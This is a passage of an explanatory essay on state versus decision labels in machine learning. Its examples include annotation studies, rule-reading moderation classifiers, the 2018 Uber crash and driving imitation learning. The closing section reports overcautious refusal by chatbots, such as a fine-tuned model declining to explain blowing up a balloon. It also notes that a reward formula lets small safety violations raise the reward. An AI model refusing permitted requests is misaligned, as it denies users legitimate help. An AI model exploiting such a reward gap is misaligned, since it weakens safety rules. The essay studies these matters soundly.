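People who know they are judging school meals might interpret "high sugar content" differently from people looking at pictures of food. To test this, the researchers ran a third condition, in which people reported only facts but knew the purpose, for example that the meals should be "healthy and wholesome". Their answers still differed significantly from the verdicts in every setting. Knowing the purpose made no significant difference for meals and dogs, and for comments it increased the share of items with a significant gap from about 4% to 10%.

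Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people weigh the two kinds of error differently. Wrongly calling a skirt short only misdescribes it, but wrongly finding a violation could harm its owner. The threshold formula from the first section shows how this would work. Suppose a person is 60% sure that a skirt counts as short. If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and she reports a short skirt. If wrongly finding a violation is three times as bad as missing one, the threshold rises to 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75, and she lets the skirt pass.

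How the researchers computed violations may also contribute. If people carelessly mark each absent feature 5% of the time, an item with none of the three has a 14% chance of counting as a violation, since one slip is enough. Someone who gives a single verdict has only one chance to slip. The fact-reporters did mark 11 of the 12 features more often than the people giving verdicts, but this isn't conclusive, because anyone who had just answered "no violation" would have looked inconsistent if they then marked a forbidden feature.

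If the explanation based on the consequences of errors is right, a school might not need verdict labels. It could train a model on factual labels and count a feature only when the model gives it a high probability, much as Autor and colleagues accounted for the harm of a missed pneumonia after training. This looks promising for meals and dogs, where nearly all the disagreement ran in one direction. Balagopalan and colleagues report that the gap persists across a range of thresholds, but they appear to have used the same threshold for both kinds of label. Testing this remedy would require a stricter threshold for the factual labels.

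### Testing against verdicts

The researchers next trained image and text networks on each kind of label and tested them all on verdicts for new items. The networks trained on fact labels were less accurate in all four settings, and more often predicted a violation where people had seen none. Using fact labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20% to 40% noise to the training labels or removing 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching from fact labels to verdict labels raised accuracy by 5.5%, while using a larger network raised it by 2.1%, although results in that setting varied a lot between runs.

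This comparison favours the verdict labels, because the test used the same kind of label. If the researchers had tested the networks on computed violations, those trained on facts would presumably have scored higher, and those trained on verdicts would have looked too lenient. The experiment shows that the two kinds of label measure different things, and which one a school should use depends on what it wants.

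Balagopalan and colleagues argue that such systems exist to automate the judgments people reach, so a person's verdict is arguably the correct answer. This argument has some merit, because a written rule rarely covers everything, and a person may sensibly overlook a tiny logo on a shirt even though the dress code bans all images. Courts usually ask a jury for its verdict without requiring it to report its findings of fact.

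However, the verdicts came from online workers with nothing at stake. A head teacher might be more lenient than they were if the penalty were sending a child home, and less lenient if it were only a reminder. Leniency depends on the context of the decision, so a verdict label can go out of date when the penalty changes, even if the rule stays the same.

The facts in this study were also rather vague. To decide whether a dog is "large", annotators need a cutoff. If they had estimated the dog's weight instead, the landlord could have chosen the cutoff afterwards. The eye specialists in the study by Krause and colleagues had the same problem when they recorded "within one disc diameter" instead of the distance.

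### When the school allows fried food

Suppose that a school has labels for 100 meals and decides that fried food is now acceptable. The other two parts of its rule stay the same:

| Features present | Meals | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 40 | Pass | Pass |
| Fried food only | 20 | Violation | Pass |
| Fried food and at least one other | 15 | Violation | Violation |
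| Only sugar, too little fruit and vegetables, or both | 25 | Violation | Violation |

A school that stored the features can quickly recompute every label, and the number of violations falls from 60 to 40. If the school stored only verdicts, 20 of its 60 "violation" labels are now wrong, and someone has to review all 60 meals to find them. The 40 meals that passed don't need review, because relaxing a rule can't turn an acceptable meal into a violation. Moving a model's threshold would not help either, as with patients A and B in the first section.

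If the school instead bans sweetened drinks, the advantage mostly disappears. Neither dataset records which meals include a sweetened drink, so with either one, someone has to check the 40 meals that used to pass.

Balagopalan and colleagues' verdict dataset would remain more useful after the change than bare verdicts, because their annotators also marked reasons. The school could cross out "fried food" and keep the violation wherever another reason remained. This might miss a few meals that still break the rules, since a person who has found one clear violation may look less carefully for a second. Still, asking for a verdict and its reasons takes little more work than asking for the verdict alone, and it preserves both the human leniency and most of the facts.

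For developers who already have a large set of fact labels, Balagopalan and colleagues suggest training the model further on a smaller number of verdicts, or at least testing it on verdicts from the setting where it will operate.

### Whose standard the annotator applies

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), distinguishes two ways of handling annotators' opinions. In what they call descriptive annotation, annotators give their own opinions so that researchers can study how views differ. In prescriptive annotation, they set their opinions aside and apply one written standard so that a model can learn to apply it consistently. This sounds similar to the distinction between labelling facts and labelling rule violations, but it is a different one.

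They tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts with three groups of 20 annotators. The first group said whether they personally found each post hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to say whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.20 in the first group, 0.78 in the second and 0.15 in the third. The short definition evidently did not improve agreement, and without detailed guidelines people fell back on their own views.

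All three groups were describing the post, and none had to decide what to do about it. The two distinctions can therefore combine in four ways:

| | Annotator's own standard | Written standard |
|---|---|---|
| State label | "Do you feel this post is hateful?" | "Does this post meet our definition of hate speech?" |
| Judged action | "Would you remove this post?" | "Do our content rules require us to remove this post?" |

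Balagopalan and colleagues also use the word "descriptive", but for labels that report facts. They point out that both methods that Röttger and colleagues compare are descriptive in that sense.

The annotators in the study of school meals and dress codes worked from short phrases like "high sugar content", and the experiment suggests that detailed guidelines would have improved the study. They would probably have made annotators in each group agree more with one another, and might have narrowed the gap between facts and verdicts. But they would also have tied the labels to one version of the guidelines. If a platform later rewrites its definition of hate speech, labels made under the old definition are out of date even though they are state labels.

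### Classifiers that read the rules

A traditional moderation classifier infers a platform's content rules from thousands of posts that people labelled under those rules, without being given the rules themselves. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that developers must therefore retrain the classifier whenever the rules change.

OpenAI released the gpt-oss-safeguard models in October 2025. A developer gives the model a set of rules and a piece of text, and the model reasons in writing before saying how the rules apply. OpenAI had developed this method for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding the model for matching experts' judgments. Those training labels are verdicts, but the model can read the rule behind each one, just as Yamin and colleagues state in the question how bad each kind of error would be. The model can therefore learn how a verdict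 depends on the rule.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports three tests. In the first, the model read several sets of rules at once and got credit only if its answer was correct under every one. The other two use F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that really break the rules with the share of rule-breaking texts that the model flags:

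| Model | Correct under all rules | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The extra training helped most on the first test, where the model had to keep several sets of rules apart. The second test shows that labels can become outdated when the rules behind them change. OpenAI had to adapt one of its policies to account for changes since 2022, presumably because the current version of the policy no longer matched the old labels.

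OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than a model that reasons from the rules, and that reasoning is slow and expensive. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, it uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner then applies the detailed rules to it. This resembles the two-stage eye system at Moorfields. The classifiers only have to recognise what a text is about, which stays the same when the rules change.

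### Changing the rule without changing the image

A model that is given the rules may not use them. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do in *PolicyShiftGuard*, with 265 images and 28 policies. They built their labels much as the school in the example could. Three AI models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed nudity or a medical setting, and a program computed the verdict from those facts and the policy in force. A policy for medical education might allow an image that a policy for young children blocks.

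Their main score uses pairs of questions about the same image, one with a policy that allows it and one with a policy that blocks it. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. One that ignores the policy gives the same answer twice and scores 0, while one that flips a coin scores about 25:

| Model | Score on pairs |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, a specialised safety classifier | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model | 4.8 |
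| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 72.1 |

The specialised classifier scored far below chance because it hardly changed its answers when the policy changed. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports a similar result for the written rules of the social network Bluesky. A Llama Guard model often allowed insults that the rules define as rude, while a general Llama 4 model followed the rules. A classifier trained on a fixed list of harms seems to keep applying that list even when it is given different rules.

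Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard-7B from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on matched pairs, with a loss that penalises the model unless it gives the image a clearly higher "unsafe" score under the blocking policy than under the permissive one. When they left out that penalty, the model's average F1 fell from 76.9% to 59.2%. Its advantage was smaller with policies it had not trained on, where it answered 70% of individual questions correctly, compared with 78% for Gemini and 90% for people. The human figure is also relevant to the school meals. People who read the policy reached the computed verdict nine times out of ten, so the two kinds of label can largely agree when the rules are precise.

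Long rulebooks are harder. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models a conversation and a list of rules in *SafePyramid*, and asked which rules the conversation broke. The easiest lists held about 16 independent rules. The next level added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest rewrote everything in terms of invented concepts that the model had to learn from the text. These are the shares of cases in which a model named exactly the right set of rules:

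| | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole list | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole list | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

This measure is strict because a typical conversation broke about six rules and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. The last two rows are more informative. The OpenAI model could usually handle an exception when the researchers showed it one rule with the relevant context, but not when it had to find the connections in a list of nearly 30 rules. A platform with complicated rules might therefore do better to check each rule separately, though this would require many more calls to the model.

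More recent systems are designed to be faster and easier to adapt. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports that a model with 4 billion parameters reached 89.3% accuracy on one test of user-written policies and 71.8% on another. *Jev-Guard* (2026) first picks the relevant branch from an editable tree of policies and then classifies the content, with 93.7% accuracy on 7,033 cases. The tests differ too much for these figures to show which system is better.

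A rule's wording can matter as well as its meaning. In a case from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a DeepSeek model judged an AI agent's actions safe three times in a row, then unsafe after the researchers replaced some words in the policy with synonyms. *Case as Judge* (2026) instead proposes changing decisions through a collection of past cases, which developers relabel when the rules change, without changing the models. The system also stores each case's evidence in structured fields, which should make relabelling easier than if it stored only verdicts.

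### Option names that override their definitions

The name of a label can also interfere with its definition. The evidence comes from typed decision models, small classifiers that return a probability for each option on a list the user supplies. Each option has a short name, such as "escalate", and a written definition that states the rule. The first typed decision model, Jev, appeared in September 2026.

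In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) took 1,200 yes-or-no questions and swapped the definitions of "yes" and "no". For example, "yes" would now mean that nobody needs to inspect an AI agent's work, and "no" that somebody should. The input stated the new definitions, so a model that followed them would give the opposite word but keep the same decision. Laya, an open model of this kind, changed its decision on 76.9% of questions. When the options were named 0 and 1 instead, the same swap changed only 6.5% of its decisions. Jev changed 32.5% of its decisions with "yes" and "no", and 2.1% with 0 and 1.

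In October 2026, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram traced the cause in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*. On three standard classification tasks, one version of Laya was 85% accurate with names and definitions, and 86% accurate with names alone. It could use the definitions, since it was still 80% accurate when the names were replaced with a meaningless A and B. But when a name contradicted its definition, accuracy fell to 14%.

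The cause was a single expression in the code. Laya's software writes each option into the model's input as a name followed by a definition, whereas a similar model called VON receives only the definition. Removing the names from Laya's input made its answers identical whatever the options were called. Adding names to VON's input made VON fail too, and its accuracy fell from 85% to 23% when names and definitions conflicted. The researchers changed nothing in either trained model. Ordinary language models showed the same weakness when they scored a list of options.

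If a forum redefines "rude" but keeps the word, a model that relies on the name may keep using the word's usual meaning. Azizi and colleagues suggest asking the model the same question twice, changing the names but not the definitions. If the probabilities differ, the names are affecting the answer. Checking for low confidence would not catch the problem, because Laya tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones when names and definitions conflicted.

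Giving labels neutral names is the simplest remedy when the rule appears only in their definitions. In an artificial test of this kind, Laya had to route customer requests. Replacing the names "escalate" and "hold" with A and B raised its accuracy from 74% to 89%, while telling it to ignore the names added only about one point. But on the standard tasks, where a name like "positive" is a good guide to the answer, neutral names lowered accuracy by about five points.

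## Self-driving cars: naming objects or choosing manoeuvres

A class name can override measurements as well as definitions. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

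The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and the class largely determined where it expected the object to go. It expected vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. It treated "other" objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only from her observed movement while it continued to classify her as a pedestrian. It never did so:

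| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
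| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Those positions would have shown someone walking steadily towards the car's lane. Even when the class stayed the same long enough to build a short history, the software predicted that she would travel along the adjacent lane, because that is what vehicles and bicycles usually do.

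### Would "something in my path" have been enough?

The four classes are all state labels, and here they served the decision badly. A blunter label, such as "something in my path", probably wouldn't have made the car brake much earlier. The software had more or less that label at 1.5 seconds, when it placed an "other" object partly in its lane. It took the object to be stationary and planned to pass on the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked.

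For most of the time before then, nothing was in the car's path. The software needed to predict whether something would be there by the time the car arrived. That depended on her speed and direction, which the software could have calculated from her past positions without identifying what she was.

Even a correct warning at 1.5 seconds would have come too late to stop the car. Uber had limited how hard the software could brake and how quickly it could apply the brakes. Under those limits, a car at 44 mph needed about two seconds' warning to stop. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, because it worried about false alarms. If the car could no longer avoid a crash after the pause, the software would only slow the car gradually and sound an alert. It did this 0.2 seconds before impact.

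The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking had no such pause, but Uber had switched it off, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of them, because slowing the car gave her time to get past. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

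After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changed, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and remove the pause. In Uber's own simulation, the new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Since the new version also classified her correctly, the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the past positions would have helped on its own.

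The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, not the classification errors. She had been streaming a television show on her phone. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Better labels might have prevented the crash, as might an attentive operator or the Volvo's own automatic braking.

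### Four ways to label a road

Developers can label the same scene in several ways. For the woman in Tempe, 1.5 seconds before impact, the labels might have been:

| Kind of label | Example | What remains to be worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Object class | "Pedestrian" | Where she is going and what to do |
| Occupied space | "This space is full" | Whether it will stay full and what to do |
| Quantities a driver needs | "Nearly 30 metres ahead, crossing at walking pace" | What to do |
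| The driver's action | "Brake" | Nothing |

The first three are state labels, although the third includes only facts chosen for their relevance to driving. The fourth is a recorded action if it comes from a log of human driving.

Occupancy labels divide the space around the car into small cells and mark each one full or empty. They cover objects that nobody thought to give a category, such as a mattress that has fallen off a lorry. But a plastic bag and a rock can get the same label, even though a driver should treat them differently.

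A self-driving system can estimate just the few quantities a driver needs, such as the car's angle to the road and its distance from other cars, and pass them to a hand-written controller. In *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving*, Behl, Chitta and colleagues (2020) warn that a later stage of such a system cannot make up for anything the designers left out. In their comparison on empty simulated streets in unfamiliar weather, a system that used six such quantities completed 25% of trips, while one that used object classes completed 95%. The second system also learned to drive from examples instead of using a hand-written controller, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

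### Adding descriptions of the scene to a driver's actions

In imitation learning, a model learns to predict a driver's actions from the car's sensor data. In *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?* (2019), Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun tested whether descriptions of the scene help such a model. They recorded 3.5 hours of driving by the autopilot in Grand Theft Auto V, a video game set in a realistic city. One network learned to steer from the camera image alone. Others also received maps showing the object class, distance, motion and surface colour at each pixel. The researchers tested every network in parts of the city it had not seen in training.

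With perfect maps from the game, the success rate roughly doubled. In another version, a network trained on such maps produced its own from the camera image. The steering network therefore received only information already in the picture, and it still did significantly better. To check whether the combined network's design explained the improvement, the researchers also trained it on steering alone, without vision labels. It then needed about ten times as much driving data to do as well.

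The networks completed at least 97% of trips on city streets they had seen in training, with or without vision labels, so the labels helped with generalization. Maps of object classes and of distance helped most. *SeGo-WAM* (2026) applies a similar idea to a robot, whose action module can access the meaning and distance of objects but not the colour image.

All of Zhou and colleagues' driving networks learned from the autopilot's actions, so the experiment compares action labels alone with action labels plus state labels. It is weak evidence about a situation like the one in Tempe, because the networks controlled only the steering, while a simple controller held the car at 25 mph. The experiment also used only 3.5 hours of driving, and a company with a large fleet might be able to learn from actions alone what these networks needed state labels to learn.

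### Six classes are enough, but five are not

Labelling every pixel in a street photograph can take a person 90 minutes, so Behl and colleagues measured how many object classes a driving network needs. They trained networks to imitate the autopilot in the CARLA driving simulator, then tested them in an unfamiliar town and weather.

They began with perfect maps of 14 classes, including buildings, fences, poles and vegetation. Reducing these to seven improved driving slightly. The network with 14 classes had been more hesitant and had more often run out of time. Removing the sidewalk as well made little difference, and left six classes: road, lane marking, vehicle, pedestrian, red light and green light. But when the researchers merged lane markings into "road", the share of successful trips fell from 67% to 29%. (*Semantic Label Reduction Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019) also looked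 for classes to merge by asking which ones affect the driving decision.)

A lane marking is a strip of paint, so someone describing the physical scene could easily treat it as part of the road. It deserves its own class because of how drivers use it. The labels still describe a state, but driving decisions helped determine which states to describe.

The classes also did not need precise outlines. The researchers estimated that people would need 7,500 hours to label 6,400 images in detail with 14 classes, but only 50 hours to label 1,600 images with six classes, using rectangles for objects such as cars and pedestrians. The network trained with the simpler labels succeeded on 58% of trips, compared with 50% for the network trained with the detailed ones. A network that learned actions directly from the same driving images, without object labels, averaged about 26% over five training runs,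 and its results varied much more from run to run.

The shorter list suits the trips in this test. But a car that had to obey stop signs would need the "traffic sign" class, which the researchers removed. To add it, they would have to go back to the images, as with the school's ban on sweetened drinks.

### Learning to brake from the brake light

Recorded driving is an attractive source of labels because it needs no annotators. But a model trained on it may learn a cue that accompanies an action instead of the reason for the action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explains this problem, known as causal confusion, with the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes.

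Suppose the camera sees both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the model learns to brake when the light is on. It also does well on new recordings, where the light is just as reliable. But when the model drives the car, the light stays off until the model brakes, and the model doesn't brake because the light is off. A model that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead.

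Epic's first sepsis model could similarly use doctors' orders as evidence of what the doctors suspected. Doctors kept placing orders after hospitals installed the model, but a self-driving car replaces the driver whose actions provided the evidence.

Subtler cues than a brake light have the same effect. In an experiment that de Haan and colleagues cite, researchers trained two networks on simulated driving and gave only one the car's recent path. That network predicted the recorded driving better, but when the two networks drove, it needed 2.9 interventions on average, compared with 1.3 for the other. It also had more collisions, 6.5 compared with 3.4, though the collision figures varied widely.

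As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues train one network that can act with any combination of its inputs hidden. They then find out which combination works, either by letting the network act and measuring its success or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations. Both methods require information beyond the original recordings, because the cue and the cause nearly always appear together in them.

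*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) found causal confusion in more realistic simulated driving and named one form of it the inertia problem. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) explains that low speed and no acceleration usually occur together in recorded driving, as when a car waits at a red light. A model that receives the car's speed as input can therefore learn to keep a stopped car stationary, so that it never sets off again.

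One remedy, which Behl and colleagues also used, is to train the network to estimate the car's speed from the image as well as predict the driver's action. This adds a state label and presumably encourages the network to look for signs of movement in the scene.

As with sepsis, a model trained on a state label can still learn such shortcuts, but here it is less likely to. Drivers brake for many reasons besides pedestrians, so the dashboard light predicts braking much better than it predicts the label "pedestrian ahead". The light is even less useful if the label must also give the pedestrian's position in the image.

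*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026) describes causal confusion as a persistent hazard of imitation learning. For instance, robots have learned to base their actions on the camera's viewpoint and ignore their instructions. The paper notes that researchers have had to either devise a separate fix for each form of the problem or repeatedly ask an expert for the right action, which works more generally but is expensive.

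### Failing to see and failing to choose

When a car drives badly in a new place, its developers need to know whether it misread the scene or chose the wrong response to it. *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to measure each kind of error. It treats an agent as a recognition part, which turns images into a representation, and a decision part, which turns the representation into actions.

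Regret is the difference between the reward an agent earns and the most that any agent could earn. Let V(ρ, π) be the expected reward, with later rewards counting for less, from recognition part ρ and decision part π. For an agent made of ρ₀ and π₀, the regret splits in two:

recognition regret = (best V with any ρ and any π) − (best V with ρ₀ and any π)

decision regret = (best V with ρ₀ and any π) − V(ρ₀, π₀)

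Recognition regret is therefore the loss that remains even when the agent uses its representation as well as possible, and decision regret is the extra loss from using it badly.

Nobody knows the best possible agent for a real road, so Hüyük and colleagues estimate the two amounts by retraining. They take an agent trained in one environment and retrain only its decision part in a new one. The improvement is the decision regret. They then compare this agent with one with both parts trained in the new environment, and the remaining gap is the recognition regret.

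They tried this in small mazes where an agent had to fetch a key and unlock a door in one of three positions. In training, the colour of the key and door always matched the door's position. In the test, both were grey. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible regret, the results were:

| What the agent could see | Total regret | Recognition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
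| Everything except colours | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Everything except the door | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.23 |

All three agents did well in training. The first agent's representation mostly kept the door's position but also included the colour, and its decision part did not know what to do with grey. Hüyük and colleagues call such a representation over-specific. A self-driving car would have the same problem if it represented the make and model of every other car and then met a new model. The agent that could not see the door had learned to rely on colour, so its representation was under-specific, and retraining the decision part alone could not make up for the missing position. (The split between the two kinds of regret varied a lot between runs, so the exact shares matter less than which one is larger.)

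The distinction helps developers decide which labels to collect. When recognition regret is high, they need better descriptions of the scene, as when the eye system at Moorfields was used with a new scanner. If most of the regret comes from decisions, new examples of what to do will help more. Under these definitions, the one-second pause in Tempe was a failure of decision, and discarding the woman's earlier positions was a failure of recognition, because no braking rule could recover her direction from the remaining data.

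### From Boston to Singapore

Driving systems published in 2025 and 2026 learn from different mixtures of these labels. SparseDrive, a planner that several recent studies use as a test case, learns to locate objects and lane lines and to predict a human driver's path. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers entering a new city currently record human driving there and train their systems further on the recordings. Some research systems instead learn by trial and error in a simulator, without copying human drivers.

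Moving from Boston to Singapore is a demanding test because people in Singapore drive on the left. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained SparseDrive on Boston data and tried it in three districts of Singapore:

| Place | Average distance from the human driver's path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 0.51% |
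| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.45% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.10% |

Learning about objects and lanes did not make the system safe to move to Singapore. Adjusting the model during the test helped somewhat, reducing the collision rate in One-North to 0.25%. *RoCA* (2025) added a module to another planner and more than halved that planner's collision rate on the same move, without using Singapore data.

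Wang and colleagues found that a model trained to copy drivers also copies the side of the road they use. A model trained on Singapore drivers kept to the left in Boston. A model trained on Boston drivers reached its goal in only 42% of nine-second simulated scenes in Singapore. The researchers then let the Boston model practise on Singapore's maps against copies of itself. It gained 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road, with a further penalty for straying too far from its original driving style. Its success rate rose to over 90% without any recordings of Singapore drivers, and its driving became more like theirs.

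*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) used no human driving data, even at the start, and trained a model only by rewards and penalties in a simulator built on real maps. On a scale of how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic, a model trained only on American maps scored 0.747 in Singapore, against 0.748 for one trained on maps that included Singapore. The simulator penalises driving against a lane's direction, so the model probably learned to follow the lane, which works in both countries. A model that copies American drivers can do equally well in the United States by learning to keep right, but that rule fails in Singapore, where traffic keeps left.

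These two studies test only decision-making, because the simulators give the model the positions of lanes and other vehicles. A real car would also have to recognise Singapore's streets through its sensors, as SparseDrive did. Retraining only SparseDrive's planning part on Singapore data, as Hüyük and colleagues did with their maze agents, would show how much of its extra error comes from planning and how much from recognition.

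## Chatbot refusals: learning when to refuse or what is harmful

A chatbot has to judge whether a request is dangerous and decide how much of an answer to give, much as a self-driving car has to recognise what is in front of it and choose a response. Until 2025, OpenAI's safety training concentrated on the decision, by teaching models which requests to refuse.

Developers first pretrain a chatbot's language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward for each answer it writes.

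Refusal training uses both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and in effect labels each request "comply" or "refuse". The fine-tuning examples pair harmful requests with a stock reply such as "Sorry, I can't help with that". During reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for refusing the requests it should refuse and answering the rest. At OpenAI, written content rules determined which requests to refuse, so the label was a prescribed action.

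### Two ways to ask about a balloon

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI argue that refusal training teaches a model when to refuse, but not what makes an answer unsafe. The questions "How do I inflate a balloon?" and "How do I blow up a balloon?" have the same harmless answer, so a model that had learned what makes an answer unsafe would treat them alike, while one that had learned only which requests to refuse might refuse the second because of the words "blow up". In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Kim and Kim report that a small Llama model they had fine-tuned on ordinary refusals declined to explain how to blow up a balloon, and advised caution when handling one.

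Models can also answer dangerous requests that are worded innocently. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, fully answered a request for hazardous technical details but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information.

Many requests are "dual-use", meaning the answer could be used for good or harm. A student and a would-be attacker might ask the same question about a virus, and a general explanation could help the student without giving the attacker anything useful. But neither "comply" nor "refuse" describes that answer, so people who write the rules for a refusal-trained model have to choose between refusing whole subjects and risking a fully detailed answer.

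OpenAI's old labels allowed for only two actions. Under the company's earlier rules, the model had to refuse any request that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or looked too much like one that did. The test now is whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. A question about car thieves' tactics, for example, can get a broad overview of well-known methods. As with the school meals, someone would have to review the requests labeled "refuse" to find those that should now get an overview.

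### Scoring the answer instead of the request

OpenAI replaced refusal training with "safe-completion" training in GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. During fine-tuning, the model learns to choose among three kinds of response. If the request is harmless, it answers directly. If the rules restrict the subject without forbidding it, the model gives general guidance and leaves out operational details. If it can't safely help even in part, it declines, briefly explains why, and suggests something else.

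To produce the fine-tuning examples, the developers attach the content rules to each request and have a reasoning model write its reasoning and an answer. A second model checks the answers against the rules, and the developers discard any that are unsafe. They remove the rules from the requests before training on the examples. The finished model therefore has to rely on what it learned about the rules in training, unlike the classifiers that read their rules each time.

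In the reinforcement learning stage, two other models score each answer from 0 to 1. The safety score s is 1 if the answer fully complies with the content rules, 0 if it clearly or severely breaks them, and somewhere between for a minor or borderline violation. The helpfulness score h is high if the answer does what the user asked. It can also be high if the answer helps indirectly, by offering safe alternatives or explaining a refusal well. The reward is the product of the two:

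r = h × s

Suppose someone asks how thieves get into parked cars. With invented scores, three possible answers would earn these rewards:

| Answer | h | s | r = h × s | Reward for obeying the label "refuse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full step-by-step instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Overview of common methods, with advice for car owners | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 |

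The old label treats the overview as just as wrong as the full instructions, but the new reward scores it far above both the full instructions and the bare refusal. Multiplying the scores matters because adding them would give the full instructions 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1, which are almost the same.

Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as being as helpful as possible within the limits of safety, but the formula does not quite enforce a limit. An overview with a few borderline details might score 0.95 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety. Its reward would be the product, 0.76, which is more than the 0.7 for the fully compliant version, so a small violation can increase the reward.

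### Nine thousand requests, sorted by intent

To compare the two methods, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 anonymised requests from ChatGPT users, two thirds of which concerned illicit behaviour, and collected four answers to each. Another model classified the intent behind each request from its wording. It also marked every answer safe or unsafe under the content rules, and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

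| Apparent intent | Safety, compared with refusal training | Helpfulness of safe answers, compared with refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Slightly higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher |
| Malicious | Similar | More than 1 point higher |

The improvement in safety came on requests with unclear intent, as the criticism of refusal training predicts. The large gain in helpfulness on malicious requests is less impressive than it looks, because the rating scale gives a bare refusal 1 point, a refusal with some safety education 2, and one with useful alternatives 3. A model can therefore gain a point or two just by adding safety education or alternatives to its refusals.

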